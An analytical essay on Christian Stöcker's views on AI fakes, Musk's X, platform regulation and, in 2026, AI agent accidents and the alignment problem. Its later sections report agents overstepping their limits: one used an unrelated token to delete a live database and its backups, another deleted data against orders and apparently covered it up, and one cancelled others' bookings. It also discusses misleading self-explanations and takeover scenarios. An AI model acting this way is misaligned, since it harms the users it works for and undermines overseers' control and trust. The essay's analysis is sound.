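Stöcker was more cautious about AI fakes in 2024 than in his 2023 lecture, saying "We haven't seen the huge flood yet". When Iran attacked Israel with drones and missiles in April 2024, false videos spread widely, especially on X, and some had millions of views. He noticed that many came from computer games. Others were "shadow fakes", real recordings from another place or year with a new caption. His impression, which he stressed was not based on a representative study, was that such material was still more common than AI fakes because it already existed and fooled people easily.

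He still expected AI fakes to increase, because the cost of making each additional one was falling. He also expected somebody to release a well-made fake at a decisive moment, too late for anyone to correct it. His argument about cost is incomplete, because reusing an old video costs almost nothing either. With AI, the forger no longer has to find a suitable recording and can show exactly the event that people are waiting to see.

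The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 was a good test of Stöcker's prediction that AI fakes would increase, and he was right. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found AI-generated videos of Iranian missiles and of destruction in Israel, and the three most popular fakes had over 100 million views in total. The team also found old recordings and a clip from a flight simulator, so AI had added to the older methods without replacing them. Fact-checkers look for striking cases, so their finds do not show which kind is more common, and people who viewed the fakes did not necessarily believe them.

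### Musk's X and the case for leaving

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X. Stöcker told ZEVEDI that Musk was rebuilding it "with full intent" into a disinformation machine that appeals to right-wing extremists. There is good evidence that the company relaxed its controls. According to a 2025 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, X severely cut its moderation teams, withdrew from EU co-regulatory agreements and moderates little compared with other networks. A study by Hickey and colleagues, summarised in Medienanstalt NRW's *Newsletter Informationsintermediaere Vol. 19*, found substantial hate and no reduction in inauthentic activity under Musk. Stöcker's reading became more plausible when Musk openly endorsed the AfD before Germany's February 2025 election, though none of this proves what Musk intended.

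Stöcker thought elected politicians should not produce content for X, whose owner chats there with Björn Höcke, one of the AfD's most radical politicians. He said journalists could decide case by case. Each group is on X because the other is, so he expected journalists to leave if the politicians did. This is a coordination problem, because a politician who leaves without the others loses an audience and changes little.

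Yet Stöcker wants journalists to stay on TikTok. He says the AfD employs far more social media staff than any other German party and can speak directly to young people who have no other source of information. He therefore thinks newsrooms should follow the audience and accept the format, as they once accepted a 30-line limit on news items. The concentration of online attention supports his argument. The media scholar Martin Andree, quoted in heise online's *Missing Link*, found that German users spend 71.8 per cent of their time online on the 100 largest platforms.

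The two recommendations are not fully consistent. Stöcker says facts need to be present wherever a substantial part of the population spends its time, and that applies to X too. The difference must be that politicians and journalists are a large part of what makes X attractive, whereas their absence would hardly affect TikTok. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how many other users would stay on X without them.

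Stöcker drew another argument from the election campaign. Marsh and Scott (2025), in *The Musk Effect*, analysed posts on X by German politicians and organisations opposed to the far right. References to Musk and his support for the AfD dominated the most viral posts. Software that ranks posts by engagement treats anger from supporters and opponents alike, so people who attacked Musk on his own platform may have helped keep him at the centre of attention.

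Musk's influence on voters is much less certain. Thorsten Benner said in an interview republished by his think tank GPPi (2025) that few Germans would vote for the AfD just because an American billionaire endorsed it, and that the outcry against Musk would not deter many either. The party won 20.8 per cent, only slightly more than polls had shown before the endorsement. Party leader Alice Weidel's reach on X did grow significantly, and SynoSys' *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk's attention on X?* investigates whether Musk was the reason. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether he changed X's ranking or drew his many followers' attention to her.

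Politicians were slow to take Stöcker's advice to leave X. In January 2025 the German government faced calls to quit the platform, and several politicians and many organisations had already left, according to DW's *As Musk pushes AfD, German officials consider ditching X* (2025). In May 2026 the Greens, the Social Democrats and the Left announced that they were leaving together. Grüne im Bundestag (2026) give much the same reason as Stöcker, that democrats should not legitimise the platform by their presence, and call on the chancellor and the ministries to follow. Leaving together largely solves the coordination problem for these three parties, but journalists still have a reason to stay as long as the government does.

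Stöcker distrusts other owners too. In a Spiegel column on Meta's plans for AI, he advised users to stay suspicious of Mark Zuckerberg's visions because of the "collateral damage" his company had caused over the years. Collateral damage is unintended, so this is a milder charge than the one against Musk. It also calls for a different remedy, because better rules can restrain a careless company more easily than an owner who intends the damage.

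### No right to reach

Stöcker rejects a general ban on lying because he thinks any institution that decided what counts as a lie would be totalitarian. An open society therefore cannot fully defend itself against disinformation, and he says it should not try to. But he says that people's right to express an opinion gives them "no right to reach", so a state could require a platform to stop promoting a post that is clearly false.

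This does not fully avoid the difficulty, because somebody still has to decide whether the post is false. Courts already do so in some cases, such as defamation, and Stöcker wants the authorities to use existing law fully. When people report plainly illegal posts, he says, X often replies that the posts do not break its terms of use. Hate speech and disinformation also grow with the networks, while the number of public prosecutors stays the same. He compared the platforms to monster trucks rolling through the public sphere while policemen who are far too small wave their arms.

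Rules about a platform's design are more promising, since they do not require anyone to judge individual posts. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create for society. Verfassungsblog's *Elon Musk, the Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that these "systemic tools" give the EU an opportunity to deal with Musk's power. Stöcker mentioned that the law also requires platforms to name a contact for authorities and to give researchers access to data.

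He considered access to data especially important. Facebook's terms of use prevented him from asking 1,000 people to open their feeds so that he could work out what the ranking software does. TikTok is even harder to study because every user sees a different series of videos. Markus Bösch, one of Germany's leading experts on TikTok, had never seen six of the ten most successful videos of 2023. Nobody could say how much disinformation was reaching large audiences there, and in 2024 Stöcker thought the law was still far from changing this.

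On 5 December 2025 the European Commission made its first decision under the act and fined X 120 million euros, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to public data. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Symbolic Regulation* (2025), Musk reacted by demanding the abolition of the EU, Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio intervened, and some US legislators considered a law that would threaten companies with huge damages claims if they did not follow American free-speech rules. The essay argues that the EU should not enforce the act for now, but a delay would keep researchers waiting for the data they need to test Stöcker's account of engagement ranking.

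## 2026: AI agents and the alignment problem

In the spring of 2026, Stöcker turned from platforms, where software decides what people see, to AI agents, which carry out tasks for them. In *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity*, Stöcker (2026) argues that these agents have begun to cause accidents of a kind theorists predicted more than sixty years ago. A blog posted this English version of his column on 15 May. The German column is probably a week or two older, because he writes that news of the main accident came "last week", and that news broke on 25 April.

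Stöcker begins with an incident in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of heavy traffic and many passengers apparently did not dare to get out. He still sees this as the old kind of failure, in which a device merely stops working, like a crashed washing machine or a "smart" bed that keeps its owner awake all night because a cloud service is down. An AI agent can keep working and do something its owner never wanted.

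### The nine-second deletion

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car dealers and rental agencies. In April 2026 he was using the programming tool Cursor with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), he gave the agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice area separate from the live system. When a credential did not match, the agent looked for a solution without asking and found an API token in an unrelated file. Such a token lets a program give commands to another company's service. The agent then sent Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, a single command that deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

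Crane posted his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X as lifeof_jer and blamed systemic failures at two vendors. Slashdot's *AI Agent Designed To Speed Up Company's Coding Wipes Entire Database* (2026) quotes him as writing that a whole industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the safety architecture. That is very close to Stöcker's thesis about acceleration, though Crane had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. Other developers insulted him for giving an agent too many permissions. When one advised him to hire a real developer next time, he replied, "I did. His name is Claude." By then Railway had restored the data.

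Stöcker adds two earlier cases. In February the Financial Times reported that an AI programming bot had caused an outage of an Amazon service. Amazon said that both such incidents had been "a user error, not an AI error". In the summer of 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a company's database, although the customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent apparently tried to cover this up, and then wrote that it had "panicked". Stöcker says only that you can look at the question of blame both ways.

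### From the accidents to the theory

Stöcker sees two risks in delegating tasks to autonomous agents. The agents may misunderstand our goals, or they may pursue them in ways that have highly undesirable consequences. He includes small harms, such as a company losing a database it values. He then cites four well-known figures to show that people anticipated the problem.

The oldest warning is from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene before they finish. Wiener argued that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the most famous example, an AI told to make paperclips that covers the planet with factories and wipes out humanity as a side effect. The AI doesn't need to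 hate humans to do this. If its only goal is more paperclips, any land, metal or energy that people use for something else is wasted, and so is any time it spends switched off.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared the problem to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas, who got what he asked for instead of what he wanted. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. The fourth person Stöcker cites is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind today's AI and had warned of the alignment problem years earlier. Stöcker gives none of his reasons, so the reader has only Hinton's reputation to go on. The Nobel Prize is good evidence that Hinton understands neural networks, but weaker evidence about what societies will do with them.

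The PocketOS accident fits some of these warnings better than others. Russell's genie does exactly what it is told, but Crane did not get exactly what he asked for. The agent broke rules in its instructions and, as far as anyone can tell, the deletion did not help with the task. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) also connects the accident with the old stories, but another of its examples is much closer to them. An agent got a customer a booking in a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

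Bostrom's paperclip example fits the accident even less well, because it describes a brilliant machine with a bad goal. Crane's agent had a good goal but pursued it badly. The phrase "artificial stupidity" in Stöcker's title therefore describes the accident better than the paperclips, his most famous example. His definition of the alignment problem still covers the accident, because it includes harmful means as well as misunderstood goals.

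Wiener's warning has two conditions, speed and irrevocability, and the accident clearly met the first, because nobody can read, understand and stop an unexpected command within nine seconds. But Railway recovered the data, so the loss was not irrevocable. Stöcker reports the restoration but ends on the nine seconds, which overemphasizes speed. Fast mistakes are mostly a nuisance if someone can undo them, but even a slow mistake may be a disaster if it is permanent. Still, Crane could not intervene before the deletion was complete, and he depended on another company to recover data he believed he had lost. I'd call it a near miss, which engineers in other industries also investigate.

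### Permissions or goals?

Many developers saw the accident as an ordinary security failure. *The 9-Second Database Wipe*, an essay on a personal website, says that nobody had kept the backups where the deletion could not reach them, required confirmation for destructive commands, or rehearsed what would happen if an agent guessed wrong. The essay calls alignment speculative and says that companies can build a safer architecture today.

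That is good advice about what to fix first. Separate backups would have protected the data whatever the agent did, and they also help against hackers and mistakes by tired employees. But the essay leaves out how the agent was able to delete the data. While looking for a way around an obstacle, the agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. An agent that searches like this may find permissions that a company has forgotten it granted and so hasn't restricted.

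A simple calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Suppose an agent's guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs *L*, and asking a human first costs *c*. If the human always catches the mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever

p × L > c

To take illustrative figures, if an interruption costs 5 euros and losing the database costs 50,000, the agent should ask unless the chance of error is below 1 in 10,000. If a good backup reduces the loss to 500 euros, the threshold rises to 1 in 100. Backups and permissions reduce the possible loss, while alignment research tries to produce agents that estimate the chance of error honestly and take the possible loss into account. Russell takes the second approach, proposing machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask.

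Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error is less useful than it sounds, because an accident can require both. The cases in the column support Stöcker's claim that alignment has become a practical problem, but they do not show that misalignment was the main cause of what happened. Agent incidents that companies disclosed later in 2026 strengthen his case, and hpd's *Das Problem ist nicht rebellische KI* (2026) and Blätter's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026) drew similar lessons from them.

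### What an agent's apology is worth

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." According to Slashdot, it added that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood what it was doing. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious language models as consumer chatbots.

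As Stöcker explained in 2023, a model produces an apology like any other text, by continuing the text it already has. In this case, that text presumably included the rules, a record of the commands and a question from an unhappy customer. Parts of the answer can still be useful. Anyone can check a statement about which command the agent ran against the provider's logs. The agent could also list the rules, which suggests that it had the information when it acted and that written rules alone are a poor safeguard.

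An agent's statements about why it acted are much less reliable. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the calculations inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The Replit agent was wrong about something simpler when it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Its statement that it "panicked" is therefore no evidence that it did. An apology also doesn't make an agent less likely to repeat a mistake, because a conversation does not change the model's parameters.

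Stöcker is sceptical of the software's remorse, writing that it "seemed contrite" and that agents can perfectly simulate human dilettantes. His jokes about grovelling machines make the column more fun to read, but they also make it easier to mistake a program with too much access for a guilty employee.

### Between a lost database and extinction

Stöcker treats alignment as a real problem and says it will occupy humanity more and more "in the coming years and decades", adding "Want to bet?" He does not predict human extinction or give a probability for it. He also does not say whether he still stands by his "total humbug" of 2020. The two views are compatible, since a paperclip machine would not have to wake up to be dangerous. But his reassurance in 2020 also depended on people keeping such a machine away from important systems, and Crane's story casts doubt on that.

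An accident of this kind could threaten everyone only if several conditions were met, the first being that the AI was capable enough. In *Superintelligenz*, the German edition of his book, Bostrom imagines a machine that surpasses humans in nearly every field and compares our position then with that of gorillas, whose future now depends on us. AI might reach that level through recursive self-improvement, in which systems repeatedly improve themselves. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Stöcker has complained since 2020 that institutions are unprepared.

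The machine would also have to pursue a goal for long enough to matter and resist correction. As far as the reports show, Crane's agent did neither. It had a short task, and it answered when he questioned it. Replit's apparent cover-up is a little closer to what Bostrom feared, but hiding a mistake from one customer is far easier than keeping control from everyone who wants to stop the machine. Finally, the machine would need enough power over the physical world, through weapons, biology or industry, to kill people on a vast scale before anyone stopped it.

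That makes five steps: ability, a lasting goal, resistance to correction, physical power and the failure of every defence. If each had a probability of 50 per cent once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of all five would be about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it would be 59 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and moderate disagreements about each step lead to large disagreements about the result. The column doesn't argue for any of the five steps, but it does give a reason to take the question seriously, because no cloud provider could restore the loss.

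### The case for human responsibility

*Forget the "killing machine"* (2026), an article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, puts human responsibility ahead of fear. Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn, who give their own views rather than the institute's, published it in March, before Stöcker's column, in reply to "Deadly Intelligence", a Spiegel cover story by other journalists. The story quoted two estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 per cent from Hinton. Kettemann and Efferenn object that there is no scientific way to assess such figures. Stöcker cites Hinton without the number, so the objection does not apply to him.

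Their main argument is that machines "do not simply act. They are deployed", and that people who see autonomous agency when something goes wrong are projecting it. Stöcker, by contrast, calls software agents actors. The disagreement is partly about words. Nobody told Crane's agent to look for a token, so a verb for what it did is useful. But calling this an action does not clear the people who built the agent, sold it or connected it to a live system of responsibility. German law similarly makes owners liable for what their dogs do.

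Kettemann and Efferenn cite bank lending as an example of good practice. A statistical model estimates whether a customer will repay a loan, and a credit officer then checks whether, say, a young self-employed applicant has a sound business despite a short credit history. This works because a loan decision can wait an afternoon. An agent that issues commands every few seconds leaves no time for such a check, which was Wiener's point. Kettemann and Efferenn recognize that adding more people is not enough, and recommend "humble" systems that pause when a case is too complex and needs a human decision. Such a system might well have saved Crane's database. But stopping can also be unsafe, as it was for the passengers in Wuhan.

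Stöcker largely agrees with them about present harms. They worry about biased training data, opaque decisions and software that chooses what news people see, and he had already written or spoken about all three. They also complain that the cover story left out the established debate on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed at the UN since 2014. Stöcker's 2020 warning against connecting machines to weapons belongs to that debate.

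### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff is more suspicious of the whole subject. His *AI and the New Fascism* (2025) examines the alliance between the technology industry and the new right. According to the publisher's summary, it addresses why speculation about "salvation or annihilation through AI" distracts the public from the serious harm AI is already doing. The argument applies to promises as well as fears, since a company can use both to make its product seem more powerful than it is. The book won the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's prize for political books in 2026 and spent 50 weeks on Der Spiegel's bestseller list.

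Stöcker shares much of this suspicion of technology billionaires, as his remarks about Musk to ZEVEDI showed. He differs in using an old theory about dangerous AI to help explain present accidents. His column connects a deleted database to the paperclip thought experiment, and it will probably leave readers more concerned about such accidents than about the end of the world.

There is also some evidence against the idea of distraction. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading short texts, not how parliaments spend their time or what companies lobby for,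 where Mühlhoff's argument is more plausible.

Not all the warnings come from people with AI to sell. Hinton and Russell signed a public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies also signed it, and their motives deserve more suspicion. But a danger may exist even if a company exaggerates it for commercial reasons. Given Mühlhoff's criticism, it is reasonable to ask who gains from a warning, but Stöcker's cases are also a good reason to check what AI agents can delete.
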